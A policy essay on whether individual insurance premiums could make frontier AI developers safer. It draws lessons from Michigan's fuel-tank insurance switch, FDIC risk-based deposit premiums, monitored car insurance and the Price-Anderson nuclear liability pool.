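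A rich developer would already save the full $15 million without insurance, so an accurate premium could give it no more reason to spend on safety than it already has. Trout thinks the largest developers could pay even a $20 billion claim, and concludes that insurers' best chance of making the industry safer is to correct other problems, such as overconfidence and the race between developers.

An individual premium could improve safety even at a rich company if the company underestimates its own risk. Suppose a developer with plenty of money has the same risk as D but believes it is half its true size. It would expect the monitoring to save it $7.5 million and would turn it down. An insurer with a better estimate would offer to cut the developer's premium by $15 million if it adopted the monitoring, and the developer would save that money whatever it believed about its risk.

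Trout argues partly from intuition that these other problems matter more. Trout doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. Trout also cites a survey in which 70 percent of machine learning experts said safety research should have a higher priority. The survey suggests that companies spend too little on safety, but it isn't evidence that insurers would get them to spend more.

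The evidence from other industries is mixed. In Trout's reading, insurance against small, frequent pollution has sometimes made companies less careful and at best made them slightly more careful, while insurance against oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced harm. One reason may be that insurers work harder to prevent claims that could seriously hurt them. Moral hazard may also be weaker for rare disasters. In an experiment Trout cites, it was weaker for very unlikely losses, possibly because people think so little about those losses even without insurance.

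### The cost of slowing down

Safety work can take time as well as money. Suppose the monitoring would also delay D's next model, costing D $10 million a year in profit lost to rivals. The monitoring would then cost D $18 million, so D would not adopt it even for a $15 million cut in its premium.

Much of that $10 million would go to D's rivals, so it would not be a loss to society. The monitoring would still prevent $15 million of harm, at a cost of $8 million plus whatever customers lost by waiting for a better model. Trout accepts that fair premiums alone would not correct this problem, because developers in a race would still face the same trade-off between safety and speed.

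An insurance condition that applied to every developer could raise spending on safety, because no developer would fall behind its rivals by meeting it. An insurer that covers all the developers doesn't benefit from any one of them winning, so it can insist on a minimum level of safety. But if insurers compete for clients, a developer in a hurry can choose the insurer with the weakest conditions.

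Startups may have a further reason to put speed first. Trout describes an economic model in which companies can fail either because an accident bankrupts them or because they don't earn enough. When low earnings are the greater danger, companies take even less care than you would expect from their limited assets. A startup that will run out of money unless it releases a new model this year may not worry much about a 1.5 percent chance of an accident. A high insurance premium could add to the pressure to release quickly.

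Some dangerous releases could come from honest mistakes. Suppose five developers each have a 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that the same kind of dangerous system is safe to release. If they judge independently, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one releases it. Trout calls this an example of the unilateralist's curse, in which a group is more likely to do something harmful when any one member can do it alone. An insurer that reviewed each release separately could catch some of these mistakes, but only if it did not just accept the developer's judgment.

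### Safer systems or fewer of them

A developer can also reduce its expected losses by running fewer systems or using them less. In Shavell's model, this choice is separate from how much care to take. A company that can't pay for all the harm it might cause will do too much of a dangerous activity, because it ignores the harm it can't pay for. If it must buy full cover at a premium equal to its expected losses, it will engage in the activity only when the benefit is worth the premium, even if the insurer can't observe its precautions.

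Suppose D could double the size of its operations, which would earn an extra $20 million a year before insurance but raise its yearly chance of an accident to 3 percent. Its expected loss would rise by $30 million, so the expansion would do more harm than good. With individual pricing, D's premium would rise by the same $30 million, so D would not expand. In a pool with equal shares, D's premium would rise by only $6 million, so D would expand.

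A uniform price per unit of size would do much better. If all five developers started at the same size, doubling in size would raise D's premium by about $23 million, so D would not expand. But, as with a premium based on computing power, D would have little reason to make each system safer, because at its original size the monitoring would save it only $3 million.

### Losses above the policy limit

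Even an accurate individual premium gives a developer little reason to prevent losses beyond what its policy covers. Suppose D also has a 0.1 percent yearly chance of causing a $50 billion disaster, and a different safeguard would halve that chance for $8 million a year. The safeguard would prevent $25 million of expected harm a year. An insurer with a $2 billion limit would save only $1 million a year in expected claims, so it would lower the premium by no more than that. If D also risked losing $1 billion of its own money, the safeguard would save it another $500,000 a year in expected losses. D would therefore decline the safeguard, even though it would prevent expected harm worth about three times its cost.

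Raising the limit to $20 billion would increase the saving on the premium to $10 million, enough for D to adopt the safeguard. But that is far more cover than insurers will currently sell, so it would probably need government support.

The limit matters less when the same precaution prevents both ordinary and extreme accidents. Trout similarly argues that preventing lesser catastrophes should also reduce threats to human survival, to the extent that the two are correlated. Monitoring that catches many kinds of dangerous behavior by AI agents could plausibly prevent both ordinary and extreme accidents. A safeguard against an engineered pandemic is less likely to, because it might do nothing to prevent the smaller accidents that insurers pay for. A developer with a fixed safety budget could even cut spending on pandemic safeguards to pay for precautions that lower its premium.

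An insurer could require pandemic safeguards as a condition of cover, but it would have little financial reason to. The government could require them directly. However, Shavell points out that a company that follows safety rules still doesn't pay for the harm that remains, so it may do too much of the dangerous activity. Shavell suggests that a combination of policies would work best, because each has flaws. For frontier AI, that could mean government rules for the most extreme risks and individual premiums for the losses that insurers can cover.

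## What happened to safety where uniform premiums gave way to individual ones?

Gas stations in Michigan offer the closest real test of whether individual premiums make companies safer. In 1995 the state closed a fund that had charged every station the same low price to cover leaks from its underground fuel tanks. Owners then had to buy private policies priced according to the condition of their tanks. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared the leaks that followed with those in two neighboring states that kept their funds.

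### How the state funds and the private insurers charged

Federal rules issued in 1988 required tank owners to show that they could pay for a leak. They could do this by buying at least $1 million of private insurance or joining a state fund that offered similar protection. Many owners were small businesses that a bad leak could bankrupt. *Retroactive Liability and Future Risk* (Boyd and Kunreuther, 1995) puts the average cost of cleanup and insurance at $60,000 to $100,000 per tank, while some stations took in as little as $25,000 a year.

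Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up funds in 1988 or 1989. A typical fund charged about $100 a year per tank, whatever the tank's age, material or history of leaks. A gasoline tax of about one cent a gallon paid most of the cost, so owners got cover for far less than their expected losses, and nearly all joined. In theory, owners also had to meet federal equipment standards before a fund would pay. But an official at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told Yin and colleagues that funds did not always enforce this, partly because refusing a claim could leave the pollution in the ground.

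By the mid-1990s, claims had made the funds in Michigan and Illinois insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund. Michigan stopped accepting new claims, and its tank owners needed private insurance from July 1, 1995.

Private insurers based their prices on facts they could easily check, such as a tank's age, material, number of walls and history of leaks. In 2004 the insurer Zurich charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. A past leak raised the price by 10 to 20 percent.

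These differences could make it worth replacing old tanks early. A station that replaced three 25-year-old tanks a year ahead of schedule would save about $3,300 on that year's premium, while spending the money a year sooner would cost it roughly $2,700. Under a state fund, the owner would have had the same cost but saved nothing on insurance.

Michigan changed what each tank owner paid and ended the taxpayers' subsidy. Owners still shared losses, since private insurers also spread the cost of leaks over many clients.

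### How far leaks fell

Yin and colleagues used records of about 236,000 tanks from 1990 to 2003, which let them follow individual sites, including those that closed, and compare leaks before and after Michigan's switch. They left 1995 out of the averages because Michigan switched midway through that year.

| State | Leaks a year per 100 sites, 1990–94 | Leaks a year per 100 sites, 1996–2003 | Fall |
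|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (switched to private cover) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois (kept its fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana (kept its fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell in all three states, at least partly because federal rules were forcing owners to upgrade or close old tanks. But Michigan's rate fell by about 1.5 leaks per 100 sites more than Illinois's did, an extra drop equal to 23 percent of Michigan's original rate. Across roughly 26,000 sites, that meant about 400 fewer leaks a year, or 3,200 over eight years. Cleaning up a leak cost $125,000 on average, so Michigan avoided about $400 million in cleanup costs.

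This estimate assumes that without the switch, leaks per 100 sites would have fallen by the same amount in Michigan as in Illinois. But Michigan had more room to improve because it started with older tanks and more leaks. If its rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached 3.5 leaks per 100 sites without the switch. The switch would then account for about 2,000 avoided leaks, worth about $245 million. Using Indiana's percentage gives about 1,600 avoided leaks. The benefit is large under any of these assumptions, but it could be half the published figure.

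### What tank owners did differently

About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from sites that stayed open throughout the period. The number of tanks at these sites fell by 16 percent after 1995, but barely changed at similar sites in Illinois and Indiana. The number of tanks more than 20 years old rose by 31 percent at the Illinois sites and 15 percent at the Indiana sites, but did not rise at the Michigan sites. Yin and colleagues had no records of maintenance or anti-corrosion equipment, so they could not measure those precautions directly.

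The other half came from sites that eventually closed. While they were open, these sites had about 18 leaks a year per 100 sites in Michigan, compared with 10 in Illinois, though Michigan did not close a larger share of its sites. Yin and colleagues think higher premiums encouraged owners to close their worst sites. That is plausible, but the sites that later closed in Michigan were already leaking more than Illinois's before 1995, so the age of Michigan's tanks may partly explain the difference.

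### Could something else explain the fall?

It is often unclear from studies of insurance whether cover made people careless or careless people bought more cover. This problem did not arise here, because nearly every owner used the state fund while it existed.

Owners with private insurance might have hidden leaks to keep their premiums down. Yin and colleagues thought this unlikely to explain the result. Inspectors visited 30 to 40 percent of sites each year in both Michigan and Illinois, and owners had to have the ground checked whenever they removed a tank. Failing to report a suspected leak could cost $11,000 a day. But the researchers had no hard data on unreported leaks and could not completely rule them out.

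An expected fall in leaks is unlikely to explain why Michigan closed its fund. A 1995 study for the state predicted more than 3,000 further claims by the end of 1998, and Yin and colleagues found no reason to think that Michigan's soil had suddenly become less corrosive.

They do not discuss changes to Michigan's cleanup laws at about the same time. *The Report* (2013), written for the state government by the Underground Storage Tank System Cleanup Advisory Board, describes laws from 1995 and 1996 that made liability depend on who had caused the pollution and based cleanup standards on the risk at each site. Cheaper cleanups might have made owners more willing to report leaks, and narrower liability might have made them less careful. Either effect would have raised the number of reported leaks, so these changes don't obviously explain why the number fell.

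The effect of individual pricing is harder to separate from that of ending the subsidy. A higher uniform price per tank would also have encouraged owners to keep fewer tanks, but it would not have given them a special reason to get rid of old ones. The different trends in old tanks are therefore the best evidence that individual prices mattered.

Yin and colleagues wanted other researchers to repeat the study elsewhere. Nine more states had closed their funds to new claims by 2007, which would allow similar comparisons.

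### Why Michigan went back to a state fund

Michigan also wanted insurance to pay for prompt cleanups, but private policies did not always do so. EPA (2011) examined whether tank insurance was working as the agency had intended. In its sample of 25 policies, which the Advisory Board reprinted in its own report, 22 excluded losses caused by breaking environmental laws. Policies also excluded leaks that had begun before a set date. For example, one covered a tank from 1961 but excluded leaks that began before August 2002.

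The EPA found no sign that insurers were rejecting claims excessively, but it had little data. In a Michigan survey it cited, ten owners said their insurer had paid a claim in full, three said it had paid part, and seven said it had paid nothing. Only 62 of the 556 people surveyed replied, and those with complaints may have been more likely to do so.

The Advisory Board concluded that private insurance was "not the best method" of providing reliable protection from leaks. Six of its nine members came from fuel companies or their trade groups, which stood to gain from a new state fund.

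Michigan created a fund to cover leaks from underground tanks at the end of 2014, and the Michigan Underground Storage Tank Authority now manages it. According to the Michigan Legislature's *Underground Storage Tanks* (2015), a uniform fee on fuel finances the fund, but owners must pay the first $50,000 of each claim. Those with fewer than eight tanks can reduce this retention to $15,000 by paying $500 a year per tank. The private policies that Yin and colleagues describe had minimum retentions of $5,000 or $10,000. Michigan has therefore returned to a uniform price, but owners bear more of each loss, which gives them a different reason to prevent leaks.

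### What banks did when risk cost more

Deposit insurance repays a bank's customers if the bank fails. It can encourage banks to take risks, because customers with insured deposits have little reason to move their money to a safer bank.

Several American states tried deposit insurance in the early twentieth century. Research summarized in the Cato Institute's *Stealing Deposits* compared banks before and after these schemes began, and with banks in other states, and found that insurance increased risk by weakening pressure from depositors. Insured banks made more loans and held smaller reserves, according to a Heritage Foundation summary of the same research. In Kansas, banks that joined the state scheme were more likely to fail than those that did not. But Wheelock and Wilson, cited by Yin and colleagues, could not tell whether insurance had made the members riskier or had attracted banks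 that were already risky.

However, Shoukry's *Insurance Pricing, Distortions, and Moral Hazard* (2024) cites studies that found no such effect among credit unions or among Canadian banks in the 1960s. Axios' *Deposit insurance isn't the moral hazard you think it is* (2023) reported on a paper by two sociologists, Kim Pernell and Jiwook Jung, whose data suggested the opposite of the usual view.

Until 1993, every American bank paid the same rate for federal deposit insurance. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which provides the insurance, then began to charge riskier banks more. It sorted banks into nine categories, using government examiners' ratings and each bank's capital, which absorbs its losses. The yearly premium ranged from 23 cents per $100 of deposits in the safest category to 31 cents in the riskiest.

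Shoukry, an economist at the FDIC, studied a period when similar banks faced different prices. The FDIC ran one fund mainly for commercial banks and another mainly for savings institutions. The commercial banks' fund reached its target size in 1995, so the law required the FDIC to cut its members' premiums. In 1996 those members paid between nothing and 27 cents per $100 of deposits, while members of the other fund still paid 23 to 31 cents. For a bank with $1 billion in deposits, moving from the safest category to the riskiest would have added $2.7 million a year to its premium in the commercial banks' fund but only $800,000 in the savings institutions' fund.

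Banks responded to the larger penalty. Risky banks in the commercial banks' fund were more likely than those in the other fund to move into a safer category, and its safe banks were less likely to move into a riskier one. These differences appeared mainly while the two funds' prices were unequal or just before, when banks could see the change coming. Shoukry's comparison shows that steeper individual prices work better than gentler ones, but it does not directly test individual prices against the earlier uniform price.

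Banks also found ways to avoid the charges. Those in the more expensive fund moved about 1.2 percent of their funding from deposits to loans on which they paid no premium. They also held less cash and lent more to make up for lost profit, which made them less able to meet sudden withdrawals. Some banks with deposits in both funds used a gap in the rules to move money to the cheaper one. When one such bank sold more than $8 billion of deposits in 1995, its deposits in the expensive fund fell by about $7 billion, but the buyer's deposits in that fund rose by only about $3 billion.

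At the end of 1995, more than 90 percent of the banks in each FDIC fund were in the safest category and paid their fund's lowest rate. The FDIC still charged most banks a uniform price, without trying to measure small differences between safe banks, and added a surcharge for the few that fell below the standard. An insurer of AI developers could do something similar if it could recognize dangerously weak safeguards but could not rank the stronger ones.

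### Drivers who agreed to monitoring

Car insurers can observe risky behavior more directly. In *Buying Data from Consumers* (2021), Jin and Vasserman studied an American insurer that offered drivers a possible discount for letting it record their driving for a limited time. Drivers who accepted became about 30 percent safer while they were monitored.

The drivers knew that their behavior during this period could affect what they paid later, and a client that improves only while someone is watching may relax afterward. The result therefore supports continuous monitoring more strongly than an annual inspection. It also applies only to drivers who chose to take part, and those who refused might have responded differently.

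### When insured companies polluted more

Trout's review of pollution liability insurance includes studies in which companies polluted more after they bought cover against small, frequent pollution. Insurers may struggle to trace such pollution to a particular lapse.

The contrast with fuel tanks suggests that the insurer's ability to check precautions matters more than whether the insurer is private. A tank's age and material predict leaks well, and an owner can't easily disguise them. But if a factory's pollution depends on how carefully its staff work each day, a policy based on its equipment and past claims could give them little reason to take care.

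### Which findings apply to AI developers?

| Insurance | What the insurer could observe | How often losses occurred | Number of policyholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan fuel tanks | Age, material, design and past leaks | About 6.5 leaks a year per 100 sites before the switch | Owners of about 25,000 sites |
| US bank deposits | Capital and examiners' ratings | In waves; more than 1,000 banks were on the FDIC's problem list in late 1992 | Thousands of banks |
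| Monitored driving | Driving itself, for a limited time | Often, across all drivers | A large insurer's customers |
| Pollution liability | Probably equipment more easily than daily practice | Often, in the cases where care fell | Many companies |
| Frontier AI catastrophes | Tests and safeguards, if developers give access | None so far | Perhaps half a dozen developers |

The fuel-tank study supports evaluation-based rating, because insurers based premiums mostly on the condition of the tanks and only partly on past leaks. It shows that companies will pay for precautions when an insurer can verify them and the saving on premiums exceeds the cost. This does not require many policyholders, so a single developer could make the same calculation about monitoring its agents.

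Tank insurers knew which features to look for. Engineers understood how steel corrodes, and a California study found that more than 75 percent of leaks came from tanks or pipes over 15 years old. Nobody has comparable evidence about which safeguards prevent AI catastrophes. If an insurer rewarded the wrong safeguards, developers might adopt them just as readily without becoming safer.

The evidence from gas stations also applies better to small developers than to large ones, because small developers, like many station owners, may be unable to pay for the harm they cause.

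AI developers would probably try to avoid higher premiums, as the banks did. If premiums depended on the computing power used for training, a developer might rent some of it through another company. An insurer with six clients could watch for this more closely than the FDIC could with thousands of banks, but each client would also have more money at stake.

AI developers may need stronger incentives than banks did. Shoukry found no evidence that riskier banks generally earned higher profits, so even a small surcharge could outweigh the benefits of risk. Developers racing to release a model first may have far more to gain from taking risks.

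Old risks may need separate treatment. Boyd and Kunreuther argue that public money should pay to clean up past leaks, because a company burdened by old debts may have too little left to lose from a new accident. They would leave future leaks to private insurance. AI developers have a similar problem with models whose weights anyone can already download. A higher premium can discourage another such release, but it can't undo an earlier one.

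Individual premiums cut leaks by 23 percent in Michigan, and monitored drivers became 30 percent safer, but these figures are no reason to expect individual premiums to cut AI catastrophes by as much.

It would also be nearly impossible to measure the effect of individual premiums on AI developers' safety by counting accidents. Michigan had about 1,600 leaks a year before the switch. The five developers in the earlier example, whose yearly chance of an accident averages 1 percent, would take about 32,000 years to have that many accidents. If all five joined the same scheme, there would also be no comparison group like Illinois.

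Insurers and governments would have to look for earlier signs that premiums were working, such as developers monitoring more of their agents' activity or fixing weaknesses faster. Yin and colleagues could count both old tanks and leaks, so they could check that owners were removing the tanks most likely to fail. Researchers studying AI could count precautions, but would have too few accidents to tell whether they were counting the right ones.

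## How do nuclear insurers share losses and still price each plant?

American nuclear insurers have had only one serious accident to learn from in nearly seventy years, so they can't use past disasters to compare plants' risks either. They still charge plants different premiums, but only for the first layer of cover. The second layer is about 30 times as big, and the maximum contribution to it is the same for every large reactor.

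### Why Congress got involved

In the 1950s the federal government wanted electric utilities to build reactors, but the utilities worried about the damages they might owe after an accident. Insurers worried too, because the few plants would pay little in premiums, there was no record of past losses, and the worst case was beyond anything they had covered before.

A draft report to Congress describes how insurers responded. Christopher Hanson, then chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, approved the draft with edits in *Notation Vote Response Sheet* (Hanson, 2021). The insurers contributed much of its section on insurance, which is a reason to trust its figures more than its praise. In 1956 the insurers formed a pool that offered $60 million of cover, when no other American industry had ever been able to get more than $15 million.

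Insurers were therefore willing to cover reactors, but not against a catastrophe. In the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, Congress promised up to $500 million of federal money on top of the insurers' $60 million and capped total liability for an accident at $560 million.

Congress later replaced most of the federal money with the industry's own. A 1975 amendment made the owners of large reactors share the cost of an accident above the insurers' limit, and reduced the government's promise as the private money grew. In November 1982 the 80th large reactor received its license, which brought the private money above $560 million. *2021 Report to Congress on the Price-Anderson Act* (Doane, 2021), by the NRC's top staff official, treats 1982 as the effective end of the federal promise for large reactors. The promise still covers smaller reactors, including those used for university research.

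### Who pays as the damage grows

The amounts below come from NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, dated July 2025.

| Layer | Money available | Who pays | Basis of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary policy | $500 million per site | American Nuclear Insurers and its reinsurers | Yearly premium for each site, with a later refund |
| Retrospective assessment | About $15 billion, plus a surcharge of up to 5% | Owners of the 95 participating reactors | Equal share per reactor, only after an accident |
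| Above the liability cap | No fixed amount | Congress would decide | No price |

Suppose an accident causes $5 billion of damage to the public. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) pays the first $500 million. The owners of the 95 reactors split the other $4.5 billion, about $47 million per reactor. The owner pays no more for the reactor that had the accident than for any other, and a company with 20 reactors owes nearly $950 million.

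ANI is a joint underwriting association, a group of insurers that together cover a risk the ordinary market refuses. In 2019 it had 23 members, each of which took a fixed share of every policy and had no duty to pay another member's share if that member defaulted. Together they kept 66 percent of the risk, passed 27 percent to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), and passed the rest to reinsurers around the world. Because NEIL is a mutual insurer that belongs to the plant owners, the owners were already carrying more than a quarter of the first layer themselves.

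In the second layer, an owner can owe at most $158 million per reactor for one accident, before the surcharge. It can owe at most $24.7 million per reactor in any one year (Congressional Research Service, 2025), so a full assessment would take more than six years to collect. Victims would need money sooner. *42 U.S.C. § 2210*, reproduced by OpenJurist, lets the NRC ask Congress to advance the money or, if Congress allows, borrow it from the Treasury. Later assessments would repay the advance with interest.

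The rules also provide for owners that can't pay. ANI would advance up to $30 million after one accident, which is little more than one reactor's payment for one year. The NRC can guarantee further payments. In return, it can demand a claim on the plant and its revenue, as well as the owner's consent to lose its license automatically. A pool of AI developers would need a similar provision for members that can't pay.

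The two layers, including the surcharge, cap the owners' liability at about $16.3 billion. Above that, the statute provides no federal insurance for large reactors and sets no money aside. Congress has committed itself to review the accident and take whatever action it finds necessary to compensate the public fully and promptly. The president must send it a compensation plan within 90 days of a court's finding that damages may exceed the cap. Lawmakers would still have to vote for the money, which could come from taxpayers or a special tax on the reactor owners.

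### What the shared layer added

The first layer has not kept up with inflation. In 2019 dollars, the original $60 million limit was worth $546 million, more than the $450 million that ANI offered that year. ANI's members had a combined surplus of over $300 billion, so they could have afforded more. The large increase in protection since the 1970s came from the second layer, which plant owners were required to join.

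Few other countries have anything similar. Hanson's draft compares the private money available after an accident in 11 countries. The American total, $13.4 billion in 2019, was more than the other ten combined. Germany, the only one of those ten with a comparable shared layer, came second with $2.8 billion. Japan had $1.1 billion, although the 2011 accident at Fukushima caused more than $200 billion of damage.

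ANI has at least sold cover consistently. Its limits rose after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island and again after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and it kept selling cover in the mid-1980s, when many American businesses could not buy liability insurance at almost any price. Several insurers left the pool after September 11 and one left after Fukushima, but the others carried on.

### How ANI prices a plant

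ANI can't base its premiums on past catastrophes, so its underwriters rely mostly on judgment. They compare reactors by type, use, size, location, containment and operating history. ANI charges more for bigger reactors and for those near cities.

Engineers from American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) also inspect the plants. According to ANI's *Engineering for Safety*, they collect information for setting premiums and recommend ways to make losses rarer and less severe. ANI gives a plant a discount or an extra charge depending on how its operating record compares with those of the other reactors ANI insures.

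However, Hanson's draft says that size and location usually affect the premium most, and an owner can do little about either once the plant is running. So although ANI prices each plant individually, much of the difference between premiums gives owners no reason to run their plants more carefully.

The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, or 0.22 percent of the $500 million limit. The insurers that Trout asked about frontier AI wanted 6 to 10 percent, roughly 27 to 45 times the nuclear rate. The lower chance of a nuclear accident probably explains part of the gap. ANI also has decades of experience and works under a law that settles in advance who is liable.

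ANI charges policyholders the same rate where it can't tell their risks apart. For claims by plant workers, it found nothing that clearly distinguished one site from another, so in 2019 it charged a flat $67,000 per reactor. It also charged $30,000 per reactor for running the second layer and covering possible defaults.

Nuclear property insurers have been just as cautious about drawing conclusions from rare losses. *Nuclear Property Insurance* describes an older rating plan that gave full weight to the record of ordinary losses but at most half weight to the record of very large ones, and no weight to the latter until premiums over 20 years exceeded about $12 million.

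### Refunds when the industry has few claims

To correct for its uncertainty, ANI puts about three-quarters of each premium into a reserve that it can spend only on claims and the cost of handling them. Ten years later, it returns part of that money, depending on the whole industry's claims.

A site that paid $1.1 million would put about $825,000 into the reserve. Owners got back 92 percent of the reserve premiums they paid in 2008. At that rate, the site would recover $762,000, and its final cost would be about $338,000. Owners got back only 21.5 percent of the reserve premiums they paid in 1989, which would make the final cost about $923,000. The insurers keep the interest in either case, and it provides around half their income from this business.

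These refunds suit a risk that nobody can measure well, because owners eventually get back much of any overcharge and ANI can draw on the reserve if its prices prove too low. From 1957 to 2018, ANI and its predecessors paid about $522 million in claims and expenses, roughly a fifth of the $2.5 billion they had collected in premiums by 2017.

The refund also shares losses among plants, even though ANI sets each plant's premium separately. A careful plant gets little back if other plants have had expensive claims.

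### What a safer plant saves

Suppose an owner could reduce the yearly chance of the $5 billion accident by one in 10,000, a figure invented for illustration. That would prevent $500,000 of expected public harm each year. If ANI fully recognized the improvement, it could lower the owner's premium by $50,000. The owner's expected assessment for the second layer would fall by less than $5,000, because nearly all the savings in that layer would go to the other 94 reactors.

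An owner has much more to lose from damage to the plant than from the public's claims. Cleaning up Three Mile Island cost about $973 million, nearly 14 times what insurers spent on the public's claims and the resulting lawsuits. At that cost, the same improvement would save another $97,000 a year, not counting the loss of the reactor and its electricity sales.

Much of the saving would go to the property insurer, because the NRC requires owners to insure against this kind of cleanup. Owners must now carry at least $1.06 billion of cover at each site, and NEIL is the only insurer that provides it. NEIL therefore has more money at risk in a severe accident than ANI does.

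An AI developer has no obvious equivalent of losing a reactor in an accident. Its model would still work after helping someone attack a power grid, although customers and regulators might turn against it. AI developers in an equal-share pool would therefore lack one of the strongest reasons reactor owners have to be careful.

### The mutual and the inspectors

NEIL covers damage to its members' plants and the income they lose while a plant is out of service. AM Best, which rates insurers' finances, says NEIL aims to be able to pay for two nuclear losses at the full policy limit.

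Captive International's *Nuclear power mutuals ratings affirmed* reports that NEIL can also charge each member up to ten times its yearly premium after a bad loss, though it has never done so. Members must have an investment-grade credit rating or put up collateral, so that NEIL can be fairly sure of collecting.

NEIL also requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The industry set up INPO after the Three Mile Island accident, on the recommendation of a panel appointed by President Carter (Claims Journal, *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*, 2010). INPO sends experienced staff from other plants to inspect each member, gives the plant a numerical grade, and follows up on the weaknesses it finds.

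These grades are confidential, but a bad one can cost a plant money. James Ellis, who headed INPO in 2010, listed insurance rates among the ways it holds members to account, along with pressure from the rest of the industry. The threat of losing cover altogether is probably a stronger incentive than higher rates. A plant that left INPO would lose its place in NEIL, and without NEIL it would struggle to meet the NRC's insurance requirement.

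*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* cites a case in which a utility's managers ignored INPO's warnings, and INPO took the unusual step of sharing them with the utility's board and the NRC. The utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. INPO could put this pressure on managers because it already knew the plant well and the NRC had the power to close it.

### What happened after Three Mile Island

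In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The pool of insurers had $140 million available for claims. Its adjusters gave evacuated families money for living expenses and asked them to return what they didn't spend. Families returned several thousand dollars. More than 600 people and families also received compensation for lost wages.

The insurers later settled a class action over the community's economic losses, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003. The total bill was about $71 million, with $42 million for compensation and $29 million for expenses. This was half of what the first layer could have paid, so other reactor owners owed nothing. The United States has never had to collect the retrospective assessment, so nobody knows how smoothly collection would go.

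The accident changed the system more than the payments might suggest. The NRC began to require property insurance because it feared that owners could not pay to clean up their own sites. Lawsuits over radiation became more common. The insurers raised their limit to $160 million but raised prices only modestly. They could afford to keep the increase small because their reserves were built to absorb such a loss.

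### Did insurance make the plants safer?

American plants have become safer since then. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry*, by the industry's trade association, NEI, found that every performance measure used by INPO and the NRC had improved over 20 years. According to the NRC's risk models, better equipment and fewer disruptions had cut risk by a factor of three to seven.

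Routine measures can be misleading on their own. The Oil Spill Commission's *Changing Business as Usual* notes that BP reported a fall of about 75 percent in injuries and spills in the decade after 1999. In that decade an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people, and in 2010 BP's Deepwater Horizon well blew out. The company had watched workers' injuries closely but neglected the equipment and procedures that prevent explosions. The nuclear evidence is stronger because the NRC directly models the events that lead to a meltdown, but it still consists mostly of estimates.

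The insurers' share of the improvement is much harder to measure. While ANI and NEIL were working on these plants, the NRC tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, INPO began its inspections, and utilities learned that more reliable plants earn more. Researchers could compare Michigan's gas stations with those in states that had kept their old insurance, but every large American reactor has the same regulator and liability insurer.

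INPO's part in the improvement is also open to interpretation. Jack Devanney, a critic of INPO, points out that it belongs to the plant owners, not the insurers, and calls it a bloated monopoly whose dues are about as high as a plant's liability premium. If INPO deserves much of the credit, the nuclear record is better evidence for self-regulation than for insurance. NEIL's membership rule connects self-regulation to insurance, but the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* gives another reason for owners' support of INPO, which is their recognition that any one utility's actions affect them all.

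### Is the liability cap a subsidy?

Critics of Price-Anderson argue that the cap is a hidden subsidy, because reactor owners pay nothing for the risk of causing damage above $16.3 billion. Hanson's draft calls the cost to the public "negligible," and Doane's paper makes a similar claim. Both are right about what taxpayers have spent, but the cap can still be a subsidy, just as a free insurance policy is worth something before anyone makes a claim on it.

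A rough calculation shows how much the answer depends on the method. Hanson's draft puts the chance of core damage at 5 percent over ten years, or about 0.5 percent a year, apparently for all American reactors together. Suppose one in ten such accidents does $200 billion of damage to the public, about as much as Fukushima. The one-in-ten rate is a guess, and the Fukushima figure may include costs that liability insurance wouldn't cover.

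Under those assumptions, the expected damage above the cap is about $92 million a year, or just under $1 million per reactor. That is close to what a single-reactor site pays ANI, but it comes to about a hundredth of a cent per kilowatt-hour of a typical reactor's output. If only one accident in 100 were that bad, the subsidy would be about $100,000 per reactor.

A private insurer would charge far more than the expected loss. If it had to set aside the full $184 billion above the cap and its owners wanted a 5 percent return, the capital alone would cost about $97 million a year per reactor. No insurer would sell cover on that scale, so this is not a realistic market price, but it shows why people who agree about the danger can disagree enormously about the size of the subsidy.

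Defenders of the cap reply that no utility could pay unlimited damages. One that owed $200 billion would go bankrupt, and its victims would collect only what it owned. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* argues that a cap well above what the companies could pay, backed by compulsory insurance, is better than unlimited liability. It would be better for the victims of most accidents, but the public subsidizes any company that can't pay for the worst damage it might do, with or without a cap.

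In return for the cap, victims of a severe accident would have to show only that radiation from the plant had harmed them, not that anyone was careless. They would bring their claims in a single federal court, with money already available. These advantages help with claims within the cap, but they don't give an owner any more reason to prevent damage above it.

### How well does the comparison fit AI?

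Several proposals for AI copy parts of this system, but frontier developers would have trouble copying the second layer. That layer can raise $15 billion because reactor owners can owe $158 million for each of 95 reactors. Five developers would have to owe $3 billion each to match it, and at $158 million each they would raise only $790 million. Even the nuclear pool can shrink, because each reactor closure eventually removes one payment. The number of operating reactors fell from 110 in 1996 to 94 in 2020.

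The nuclear system also depends on an arbitrary size threshold, since only reactors of at least 100 megawatts have to join the second layer. Doane warns that a plant made up of many smaller reactors could stay out of it, even if it produced as much electricity as a conventional plant. An AI company might likewise divide a project among several smaller models without reducing the total danger.

Reactors change slowly, which makes them easier to rate. ANI can expect a containment building it inspects this year to be the same next year. A frontier developer can replace its main model within months, so an evaluation would go out of date much sooner.

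Reactor accidents also have physical limits. A plant holds a known amount of fuel, and ANI can draw a circle around it and estimate how many people and how much property are inside. The damage can still be many times the available cover, as it was at Fukushima. An insurer of AI can't draw such a circle, because a model can run in thousands of places and outsiders can copy one whose weights are public.

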